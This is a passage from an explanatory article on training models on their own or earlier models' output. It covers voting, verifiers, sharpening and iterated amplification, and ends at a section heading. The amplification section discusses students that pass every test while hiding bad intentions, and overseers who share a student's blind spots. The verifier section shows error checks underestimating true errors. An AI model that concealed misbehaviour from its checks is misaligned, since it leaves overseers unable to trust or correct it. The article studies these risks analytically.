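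Epiplexity also doesn't measure skill or truth. When Finzi and colleagues gave models enough computing power to simulate rule 54 step by step, the epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because a short exact method had replaced a large collection of shortcuts. A perfect chess player would have low epiplexity for the same reason. Finzi and colleagues also warn that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a given task. The structure could also be wrong, since a teacher that made elaborate but consistent mistakes would produce plenty of learnable structure. Fixed rules guarantee correct consequences in chess and cellular automata, but nothing guarantees that the text a language model writes for its own training is correct.

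The reply therefore refutes the popular version of the argument, that synthetic data must be useless because it contains no new information, but it does not refute the strict version.

### How much an outside check adds

An outside check breaks the premise because its verdict depends on the world by a route that doesn't pass through the model. If V is the verdict, the limit becomes

I(W;Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(W;Mₜ) + I(W;V|Mₜ)

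The new term is what the verdict reveals about the world beyond what the model already held. For a pass/fail check, it can't exceed the uncertainty about the verdict. If a share p of answers pass, that is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average:

| Share of answers that pass | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
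| 1% | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |

When 1% of answers pass, a pass is very informative, but the model has to produce about 100 answers to get one. The checker's verdicts on those 100 answers supply about 8 bits in total, compared with 100 bits when half the answers pass. Very easy problems are as uninformative as very hard ones. These figures are maximums, and a checker that makes mistakes supplies less.

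The calculation helps explain the speed of the best loop in the experiment with hidden rules. Learning whether a guess at a binary digit was right reveals the digit. The benchmark contained 11,250 possible rules. If each of the first eight digits had ruled out half of them, about 44 would have remained, and five or six well-chosen yes/no questions would be enough to identify the correct one. The loop that queried the positions where its candidates disagreed most needed five rounds on average, while the one that received digits at random positions needed about seven.

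A reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict all the verdicts of a proof checker or a chess program, so it would learn nothing from them. In practice, a learner's computing power is limited, and the figures in the table apply to one that can't predict the verdicts.

A verdict supplies far fewer bits than ordinary training on text, but the gap in useful information is smaller than the gap in bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens, or word pieces, before it receives a single reward. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, each token of ordinary text supplies at most 16 bits early in training and only a few bits later. On those figures, reading 100,000 tokens late in training yields a few hundred thousand bits,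 while one verdict on an attempt of that length yields at most one. However, Finzi and colleagues estimate that learnable structure makes up only a tiny fraction of the information in text. Much of the rest is unpredictable detail, such as the exact choice of words, whereas a verdict bears directly on whether the answer was right.

### What a closed loop can and cannot learn

The argument implies that a closed loop cannot acquire new facts about the world. If a model's training data contains no evidence of how an experiment turned out, the model can't discover the result by training on its own writing about it, however many rounds it trains for. It may guess correctly, but nothing in the loop can distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones.

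The inequality allows a loop to make better use of information the model already has. A model that can multiply step by step can work out products it has never seen, then train on them until it gives the answers directly. Voting can also help, because a single answer from a model usually carries much less information than the model itself. Suppose a teacher answers yes/no questions whose correct answers are evenly split, and is right 60% of the time on each one. One sampled answer carries about 0.03 bits about the truth, while a majority over many independent samples carries almost a full bit. A student trained on the majority answers could be right nearly every time without violating the inequality, because the teacher's probabilities already favoured the correct answer. This is an example of sharpening, which means moving a model's probability towards answers that are already likely. If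 the teacher were right only 40% of the time on each question, the same procedure would make the student wrong nearly every time, which the inequality also allows.

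## Theory: how voting, selection and self-checking can beat the teacher

A closed loop can't add information about the world, but it can make a student more accurate than its teacher. The gain depends on what the teacher already tends to get right and how well the loop can pick out the teacher's better answers.

### Voting, round after round

Suppose a teacher answers yes/no questions. On 70% of them it is right with probability 0.6, and on the other 30% with probability 0.4, so its overall accuracy is 54%. In each round the current model answers every question five times, and the next student trains on the majority answers. Assume perfect distillation, so that the student gives each answer exactly as often as that answer would win the vote. If each sample is right with probability p, a majority of five is right with probability

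10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This turns 0.6 into 0.683 and 0.4 into 0.317. The next round applies the same formula to those numbers.

| Round | Questions where the right answer is commoner | Questions where the wrong answer is commoner | Overall accuracy (70/30) | Overall accuracy if the shares are swapped (30/70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
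| 2 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 68.1% | 31.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

After three rounds, the student beats the original teacher by 14 percentage points. Further rounds can't raise its accuracy above the share of questions on which the original teacher's most common answer was right. A single vote over 125 answers from the original teacher would already reach about 69.5% accuracy.

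With the shares swapped, the same procedure makes the model steadily worse. A developer without the correct answers couldn't tell the two loops apart, because in both the model gives its most common answer to each question about 95% of the time by round 3.

By Condorcet's jury theorem, as summarised in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Repeated samples from one model on one question are independent, so the theorem applies to each question separately, and an average accuracy above 50% across questions doesn't guarantee that voting will help. For example, a teacher that is right 90% of the time on two fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest has an average accuracy of 60%, but a majority vote over many samples would lower it to 40%.

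For questions with more than two possible answers, an extension by List and Goodin requires only that the right answer be more likely than any single wrong one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one tends to 1 if the right answer is more likely, to 0 if it is less likely, and to one half if the two are equally likely.

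The number of samples a vote needs depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that with A possible answers and K samples, the most common answer wins with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2). For two answers split 60/40, this bound guarantees 99% reliability with 231 samples. For a 51/49 split, it takes about 23,000. The bound is conservative, so fewer samples are usually enough, but the number needed does grow as 1/γ², so close questions take many samples to settle by voting.

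### Selection by an exact check

An exact verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, so the right answer only has to appear once and no longer has to be the most common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for pass@k. The verifier lets developers find the correct answer and train on it.

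| Success per attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five attempts per question and an exact check, the teacher in the voting example would find a correct answer 97% of the time, or 94% with the shares swapped. (On a real yes/no question a single rejection would reveal the answer, so the formula matters more for problems with many possible answers.)

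Selection helps most when p is small but not zero. A teacher that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can supply correct solutions to most of its problems, and a student that learns them will look far more capable. When p is zero, no amount of sampling produces a training example. The formula doesn't cover generalisation. Training on the problems the teacher solved may raise p slightly above zero on the ones it didn't, so that search can start to solve them in the next round, but this would have to be tested.

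### Removing noise, then forgetting

A student can also improve on its teacher without a vote or verifier, by failing to learn the teacher's random errors. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyze this for linear regression with more input features than training examples. The first model fits real examples with noisy labels. In each later round, the current model labels new inputs without added noise, and a new model fits those labels.

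With fewer examples than features, the student can't recover all of the teacher's weights. It learns only the part that affects predictions on its training inputs and sets the rest to zero. The discarded part contains both noise and true signal.

In the simplest version, the inputs vary s times as much in one direction as in any other, and the true signal lies along that direction. The number s is the spike strength. Let τ be the number of features per example minus one, r² the signal power and σ² the variance of the original label noise. The risk is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the true noiseless values. For large datasets Wu and colleagues show that it is the sum of two terms, Rₜ = Bₜ + Vₜ, where

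Bₜ = r²s(1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))²

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁/(1 + τ) + τr²s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

and V₀ = σ²/τ + τr²s/(s + τ)². The first term measures forgotten signal. The second measures noise, including a little that each student adds because its inputs are a random sample.

Take a spike strength of 25, τ = 1 (twice as many features as examples), signal power 1 and noise variance 4:

| Round | Forgotten signal | Noise | Total risk |
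|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |

The noise points in random directions, so each new student loses roughly half of it, the part in directions its inputs don't cover. The signal lies where the inputs vary most, so each student keeps 25/26 of it. In round 1, the student removes about 2.0 of error from noise and adds only 0.1 from lost signal. The risk is lowest in round 3, at just over a quarter of its starting value. By round 4, so little noise remains that the loss of signal slightly outweighs the gain from removing it. From round 13 the model is worse than the first one, and it eventually predicts zero for everything, with a risk of 25.

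The student can do this because the fresh inputs show which directions vary most and, under the model's assumptions, the signal lies in those directions. Signals in weaker directions fade faster. In a version with several signal directions, a direction with a spike strength of 4 keeps only 41% of its signal by round 3, compared with 85% for a direction with a strength of 25. The process that cleans up the student therefore also erases its weaker patterns, much as recursive sampling erases rare words.

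A falling risk can even be misleading. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and the other settings stay the same, the risk falls steadily from 4.5 towards 1, which is also the risk of a model that predicts zero for everything. The first model was so noisy that losing everything it had learned lowered the risk.

A single round of training with a penalty on large weights can also suppress noise. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, repeated self-training beat the best such penalty only when the spike was strong, and they leave a general comparison to future work. Their method for choosing the stopping round doesn't require a separate test set, but it uses the original noisy labels, so the choice still depends on real data. They also found the U-shaped error curve in ResNet-50, a neural network, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. The curve appeared at a moderate level of initial noise,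 while at a higher level the error kept falling for longer.

### Sharpening

Language models can judge the text they write. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) treats self-improvement as a search for answers that the model rates highly but seldom produces. A self-reward is the model's score for its own response, such as a grade, its probability of writing that response, or the share of its samples that reach the same final answer. In the paper's general definition, sharpening moves the model towards the responses with the highest self-reward.

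Their theory uses the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole response. Write π(y|x) for the base model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and y\*(x) for its most probable response. A new model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

Pₓ[π̂(y\*(x)|x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε

For all but a fraction ε of prompts, the new model has probability at least 1 − δ of giving the response the old model scores highest.

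The model's likeliest response can be hard to find because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose its first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, it is evenly split between two continuations, while after B it always continues the same way. Choosing the likeliest token at each step produces a response that starts with A and has probability 0.3, but the likeliest response starts with B and has probability 0.4. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the likeliest one is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method. Sharpening does this search once, during training. Once the likeliest response has a probability above one half, choosing the likeliest token at each step is certain to find it.

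Sampling can only find the favourite if the model sometimes produces it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient

C = Eₓ[1/π(y\*(x)|x)]

which is the average number of samples needed before y\* first appears. If its probability is 1% on every prompt, C is 100. A few difficult prompts can dominate the average. If the probability is one half on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, C is about 10,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C.

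They analyse two families of algorithms:

- The first draws many responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the student to reproduce it. The number of samples it needs is proportional to C/(δε²), up to other factors, which is close to the best possible.
- The second uses reinforcement learning. It rewards a response for its log-probability under the base model and applies a penalty of weight β for moving away from that model. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β). With β = 1, this squares the probabilities, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely.

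The basic version of the second algorithm also depends on coverage, and it needs the most likely response to lead the runner-up by a clear margin. A version that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the coverage condition. The number of samples it needs depends instead on how hard the model class is to explore, and for one stylised class it needs exponentially fewer. Huang and colleagues prove this but don't test it on language models, since their training experiments use only the first algorithm.

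Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. It has allowed a chess model to play better than the people whose games it learned from.

These theorems show how to reach the response the model scores highest, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues report that, for every model and task they tested, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones, which supports the approach. But choosing the most probable of many samples sometimes reduced accuracy. Weak models' probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and short responses tend to score higher because they contain fewer tokens, even when the model needed to write out its reasoning. They also found that 50 samples almost always included a correct answer, although random guessing would achieve the same on the tasks with yes/no or multiple-choice answers.

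### The generation-verification gap

Probability is only one way for a model to judge its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure that works for any judge. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers, for example its accuracy. A judge g scores each answer, and a rule w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The reweighted model f[w(g)] gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times its weight. The generation-verification gap is

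gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

In self-checking, g and f are the same model. If the student reproduces the reweighted answers with a quality loss of at most ε, it beats its teacher by at least gap − ε.

With a judge that accepts or rejects, the gap depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and β the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

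pa/(pa + (1 − p)β)

An exact verifier has a = 1 and β = 0, so every accepted answer is correct. If a equals β, the verdicts carry no information and the gap is zero. If β is larger than a, selection makes the answers worse.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question and 50 are correct. It accepts 40 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. A student trained on those 60 is right 67% of the time, so the gap between it and the model is 17 percentage points. But if the student reproduces the accepted answers and judges them as the model did, it accepts all of them in the next round. Accuracy then stays at 67%, and the gap is zero. In practice, a model's verdicts vary from one attempt to the next, so the gap shrinks less abruptly, but Song and colleagues saw it nearly close within two or three rounds.

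*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar definition in which the judge picks one answer from several. It reports a positive gap on three test datasets when the judge is a majority vote.

The gap should be large where checking is easier than solving and small where both need the same knowledge, so Song and colleagues expected none on trivia. Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly, but the gap was below one percentage point or negative. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, yet on 4-by-4 grids only the largest models had a substantial gap, apparently because smaller ones couldn't carry out the check reliably. Qwen-2's 72-billion-parameter version solved 9% of the puzzles, and selection added 17 points.

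Later work complicates this account for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that they learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. The gap usually closed once a model had seen the fact often enough. Commercial models showed the same pattern. When asked for the scores of 2013 basketball games, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

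This suggests that a factual gap should vanish for facts that a model has barely seen and for those it has learned well, but may appear for facts in between. It doesn't show that self-training could exploit that gap. The researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas a model in a self-training loop evaluates its own mistakes, which it presumably rates as more plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether selection would improve the answers.

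### Errors that the verifier cannot see

Blind spots limit all the methods that select answers. Sharpening, for instance, reinforces any wrong answer that the model rates highly.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, analyse what happens to such errors in a cascade, where a cheap model answers every query, a stronger model checks the answers, and a teacher replaces the rejected ones. The cheap model is the student, and it trains on the teacher's corrections. Let q be the share of the student's answers that are wrong and β the share of those errors that the verifier accepts. The errors then fall into two groups, a detectable share d = q(1 − β) and a blind share b = qβ. One round changes them like this:

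dₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)dₜ

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − γ(dₜ − dₜ₊₁) + αbₜ

Training removes a fraction c of the detectable errors, and γ measures how much of that improvement, if any, carries over to the blind errors. The last term applies only if the student also trains on its own accepted answers, and α measures how strongly that reinforces the blind errors.

In an invented example, 40% of the student's answers are wrong and the verifier misses a quarter of those errors. Each round removes half of the detectable errors, and nothing carries over to the rest:

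| Round | Errors the verifier catches | Errors it misses | Share of errors missed | Errors missed if accepted answers are also training data (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 40% | 11% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 10% | 57% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 10% | 73% | 13.3% |

As the student improves, the share of its answers that the verifier rejects falls from 30% towards zero. Anyone relying on the verifier would think the student was approaching perfection, but one answer in ten is still wrong. The verifier hasn't changed, and it misses a growing share of the errors because training has removed the ones it could catch.

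The last column shows how a loop can reinforce an error. Once the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the training data treats it the same as a right one. Training makes the student more likely to give that answer, the same verifier accepts it again, and it appears in the training data more often. If the self-reward is the current model's own probability of a response, training on the error also raises its score.

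Generalisation has the opposite effect. If a student learns a better method from the teacher's corrections, it may also stop making some of the errors that the verifier missed. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, 33% of the delivered answers were wrong at the start. Training only on corrections reduced this to 25%, while adding the student's accepted answers gave 30%, so reinforcement undid part of the gain from generalisation. With a perfect verifier, the delivered error fell to zero. Rajput and colleagues concede that the error floor follows almost arithmetically from how they built the simulation, so it provides little evidence of how high the floor would be for a real model.

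Their experiments with language models didn't reach that floor, because fine-tuning on the corrections made the students worse. They did show that a verifier can badly underestimate the errors in a loop. On school maths problems, the verifier's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, reported in a company preprint, but the difference is too large to be chance variation between runs.

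They also measured blind spots before any training. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of errors it accepted rose from 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. The better students' remaining mistakes were harder to spot, but more wrong answers didn't necessarily get through, because better students make fewer mistakes. Song and colleagues similarly found that, with a fixed judge, the gap shrank as the model producing the answers became stronger.

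A stronger verifier accepts fewer wrong answers but can also reject correct ones. On hard maths problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini as the verifier cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so some of the answers it rejected were correct.

Several verifiers can cover one another's blind spots if they fail on different things. In the simulation, four verifiers with independent blind spots reduced the final error from 25% to 14% when any one of them could reject an answer. Real models' errors are less independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, all built on the same model but given different inputs. Their accuracies ranged from 84.7% to 86.7%. If their errors had been independent,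 a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 87.7% of the time. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about past stock index prices, each was right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

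## Iterated amplification: the proposal and the dispute over accumulated errors

Voting and selection help only if the model already gives a good answer some of the time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a loop meant to produce answers the model would never give on its own. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the results. A student model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and copies of that student help with harder questions.

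### How the loop works

Christiano's scheme goes by two names: iterated amplification, and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrate it with the question of which of two public transport plans is better. One round runs like this:

1. The person asks a subquestion, such as what each plan would cost, and a copy of the model answers it.
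2. The person reads the answer and asks the next subquestion, perhaps about which neighbourhoods each plan would serve badly.
3. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person weighs the answers and picks a plan.
4. Developers train the model to give that final choice straight from the original question.
5. The newly trained model replaces the old copies.

At first the model answers at random, so the person ignores it and the student learns only what the person can answer unaided. Suppose that in each later round the person delegates to two copies of the latest student. The first student stands in for one person, the second for three, the third for seven and the tenth for 1,023, although each student still answers in a single step.

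*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, describes the trade-off it is meant to escape. A model that imitates people roughly keeps their intentions but also their limits. Training it to maximise a score instead can take it far beyond people, but the score is only a rough measure of what they want. Christiano hoped to avoid the score altogether by having the student imitate a person with ever better helpers, so that its ability would grow while it kept the person's intentions. The loop closely resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learns to predict the moves its own search selects, but Christiano wanted a method for tasks where no rules determine a winner, such as being a good personal assistant. The loop isn't strictly closed, because the person's judgement enters in every round, but nobody checks the answers against the world.

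Ability grows only if amplification adds more than distillation loses. If helpers raise accuracy by ten percentage points and the student loses twelve in learning to do without them, each round makes the model worse. The gain can be small even if it takes much more compute, and Christiano and colleagues would accept ten copies that do only 10% better than one. Splitting questions into smaller ones must also work for the hard questions. In the summary's very strong version of this condition, some people, given unlimited time, memory and assistants about as clever as themselves, must be able to eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. Both steps must also preserve the person's intentions.

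### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model receives a shuffling rule that sends each of up to 64 items to a new position, and must work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. The question for 32 shuffles splits into finding where the item is after 16 shuffles, then finding where an item starting from that position ends up after another 16. The other puzzles included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable defined by a long chain of other variables.

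A hand-written program stood in for the person. A second model learned to split questions the way the program did, so the program was needed less often. The main model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. It used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. However, it required about twice as much computation per question.

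The student never overtook the amplified teacher it was imitating at the time. It improved because the teacher, which contained copies of it, kept improving. Errors passed upwards. The teacher was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the student was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from the student at once. The student still learned the tasks, and the design of the experiment probably helped. When the program looked up a single fact from the puzzle, it always received the true one. In the shortest-path task, it also checked whether a proposed next point was a neighbour, and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

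A person breaking down a messy question has no perfect method for doing so and no supply of guaranteed facts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world questions. They also chose puzzles with computable answers so that they could measure accuracy, although the method is meant for questions where nobody can measure it. Christiano and Amodei described the work as preliminary when they announced it for OpenAI.

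### Splitting questions among people

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took up the question that the puzzles left open. Its Factored Cognition project aimed to find out whether small pieces of thinking, done by people who don't know the big picture, can add up to answers to difficult questions (Ought, 2018). Evans, one of the researchers, explained that the experiments involved no machine learning; people took the place of the copies.

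*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a test in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

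| What the judges assessed | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting everything would have scored 51%. The evidence helped, but the difference between 65% and 69% is about one claim, and Ought doesn't treat it as real. Ought also chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the data. For the last row, the best rule was to reject a step if almost any judge put its probability below 23%. Two other reasonable rules gave 59% and 55% accuracy on the same arguments.

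Judges disagreed widely, and a larger panel could help with that, but some of their mistakes had a common cause. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations the judges saw called the characters "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults. Anyone who sees only those quotations is likely to make the same mistake, so adding more judges wouldn't help.

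Ought's arguments had at most two levels. Its employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited the format. Some judges of the two-level arguments saw more text than judges of the simpler ones. Nobody trained a student model on the verdicts, so the experiment couldn't show whether errors would grow from round to round.

EleutherAI, a research group, tried a similar division of labour with GPT-3, an early large language model, on nested arithmetic. Working step by step, the model was right 66% of the time with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it answered directly, it was right 15%, 4% and 2% of the time. Splitting the problem helped at every depth, but with three levels, 83% of the answers a student would have learned from were still wrong. Modern models do far better at arithmetic, but the test shows that amplification can improve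 a model's answers without making them accurate enough to train on.

### How fast errors grow, and what a vote can do

Christiano had raised this problem himself in 2016. In his example, as CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, restates it, a model misbehaves 1% of the time and any single failure spoils the result. Combining ten decisions then fails 9.6% of the time. With 100 subanswers and independent errors, the chance of at least one error is

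1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The assumption that any failure is fatal is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes. A slightly wrong cost estimate may not change which transport plan is better, and the person may notice an absurd answer. The assumption is more reasonable for the failures that worried Christiano most, in which a copy works against the person's intentions.

Asking three copies each subquestion and taking the majority answer makes errors less likely. If each copy errs independently with probability ε, at least two err with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03% when ε is 1%. The chance of at least one error among 100 subanswers then falls from 63% to about 3%.

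The starting error rate greatly affects the error rate after several rounds. In the table, each answer depends on 100 subanswers, a single wrong subanswer makes the answer wrong, and the student copies its teacher perfectly.

| Round | No vote, starting at one in a million | Vote of three, starting at 1% | Vote of three, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
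| 2 | 1% | 22% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 63% | nearly 100% | below 0.0001% |

Without a vote, even an excellent model becomes useless within a few rounds. Voting changes the error from ε to roughly 300ε² in each round, so the error shrinks if it starts below about one in 300 and grows if it starts above that. Christiano argued more generally that if combining copies multiplies the error by a constant while redundancy squares it, a sufficiently reliable model can become both more capable and more reliable. Imperfect distillation makes this harder. If training the student adds more than about 0.08% new error per round, the error in this example keeps growing, however low it was at the start.

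This depends on the copies making errors independently. If half of each copy's errors are shared by all three, at least one of the 100 voted subanswers is wrong 40% of the time. If the copies share all their errors, voting doesn't help and the figure returns to 63%. Copies of one model answering the same question are likely to share many errors.

Christiano's proposed remedy, reliability amplification, replaces the simple majority with a discussion in which three copies each propose an answer and vote for every proposal they approve of. This suits open questions, where good answers can differ. If a copy chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, the copies can't get the failure rate below 1% unless they can recognise a good answer.

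The probability that exactly one of the three copies is bad is about 3ε. If the two good copies can't tell the bad copy's proposal from their own, that proposal wins a third of the time and the overall failure rate is still about ε. If they can always tell, failure requires two bad copies and the rate drops to about 3ε². Christiano expected something in between. If a lone bad proposal wins one time in ten, each pass cuts a small failure rate to about a third, and four passes, with 81 copies, would offset the increase in failures from combining 100 answers. But a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could sway the discussion, so Christiano also required the copies to be of roughly equal ability.

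The scheme doesn't help with questions on which the model nearly always fails, because the sound copies are then in the minority. Christiano treated those as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. According to *Prize for probable problems*, he also awarded $5,000 for criticism in a post by Wei Dai and the discussion around it, which concerned the difficulty of learning corrigibility, or willingness to be corrected, in small pieces. He awarded another $3,000 for an argument that security amplification is probably harder than it looks.

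### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted in 2018 that good intentions would survive the loop. He argued that if decent people each carried out one small step of a computer program that none of them understood, their decency would have no influence on the result. Christiano agreed that well-meaning copies of an agent could together build something that pursued a harmful goal, and that the method would then have failed. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't pursue harmful goals, combine them in ways that introduce none, and repeat the process.

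Yudkowsky's main worry was imperfect imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but a trained model is only an approximate copy, and its successor is an approximate copy of a system built from approximate copies. He thought the kind of error mattered more than its size. A copy that was just like the person but slightly less clever might be fine, but one that merely passed every test people could think of might differ from the person in any way they couldn't detect. He compared this to checking a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, where it is easy to confirm that the program solves the cube but hard to confirm that it does nothing else, such as secretly transmit radio signals.

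Christiano replied that he had never counted on exact imitation. He expected the students to make many mistakes and wanted to ensure that these mistakes only made them less capable and did not give them bad intentions. That would require a smarter overseer with some insight into the student's internal workings, and ways to find the rare inputs on which the student would behave badly. He said that a convincing case against either one would largely persuade him that the approach was doomed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) builds such oversight into a version of the loop in which the person and the copies together inspect the student during training and provide answers for it to imitate. This gives the student a stronger overseer, but the overseer is made partly from earlier versions of the student, which may have the same blind spots.

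The two also disagreed about how far the loop could get. Yudkowsky imagined a Go-playing network that improves when it thinks for longer, and a successor trained to start from where that thinking ended. Without the rules of Go to settle who won, training can rely only on the network's own evaluations, so repeating the process can't take it beyond what it would eventually have concluded by thinking longer. Christiano accepted that amplification likewise can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but he expected people who thought for long enough to reach good enough answers.

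Yudkowsky didn't believe that this would hold for workers who each have a single day. He asked how people who start out knowing only arithmetic could invent an optimisation method that depends on calculus, without blindly running a program that none of them understands. Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results, and testing those. They didn't agree on one in the exchange. Ought's film reviews were too easy to serve as such a test, since one reader could have checked each claim in a few minutes. The 2018 puzzles were also unsuitable, since they came with a recipe for splitting them.

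### Reasoning models as a version of the loop

The idea has come up again with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord treats that reasoning as the amplification step. A developer could have an ordinary model such as GPT-4o reason at length, as the early reasoning models o1 and R1 do, and then train a new model to give the final answers without the reasoning. The new model would then reason at length, and the cycle would repeat. Ord thinks this could produce rapid progress and would arguably count as recursive self-improvement. He also says it may not work, because the gains may level off quickly, each new model may need many more parameters than the last, or the rounds may take too long.

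In this version, no person decides how to split the question or weigh the parts, though those decisions were supposed to carry human intentions from round to round. Ord's comparison therefore concerns whether ability would grow, and has little bearing on Christiano's hope that intentions would be preserved.

The training of actual reasoning models also differs from the loop that Ord describes. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 post, reports that OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in its o-series to longer reasoning and to reinforcement learning that made the reasoning better. This training strengthens the amplification step itself, whereas in Christiano's loop the student learns to manage without that step. When the reward comes from an automatic check, as it can in maths and programming, the training also has the outside signal that iterated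 amplification was designed to do without.

For work that no program can check, such as essays, Ord suggests generating many candidates, editing them over several rounds, and keeping those that score best for originality, insight and lack of detectable errors. The judge scoring them would still have blind spots, which the next model would inherit.

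## Experiments in which successive models train on earlier models' output

Most experiments on successive models leave out amplification and checking, so they show the effect of copying a teacher's output without improving it first. They confirm that copying loses something, as the theorems on drift predict. Researchers still disagree about how much, partly because they used different training loops and measured different things.

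### The first experiments

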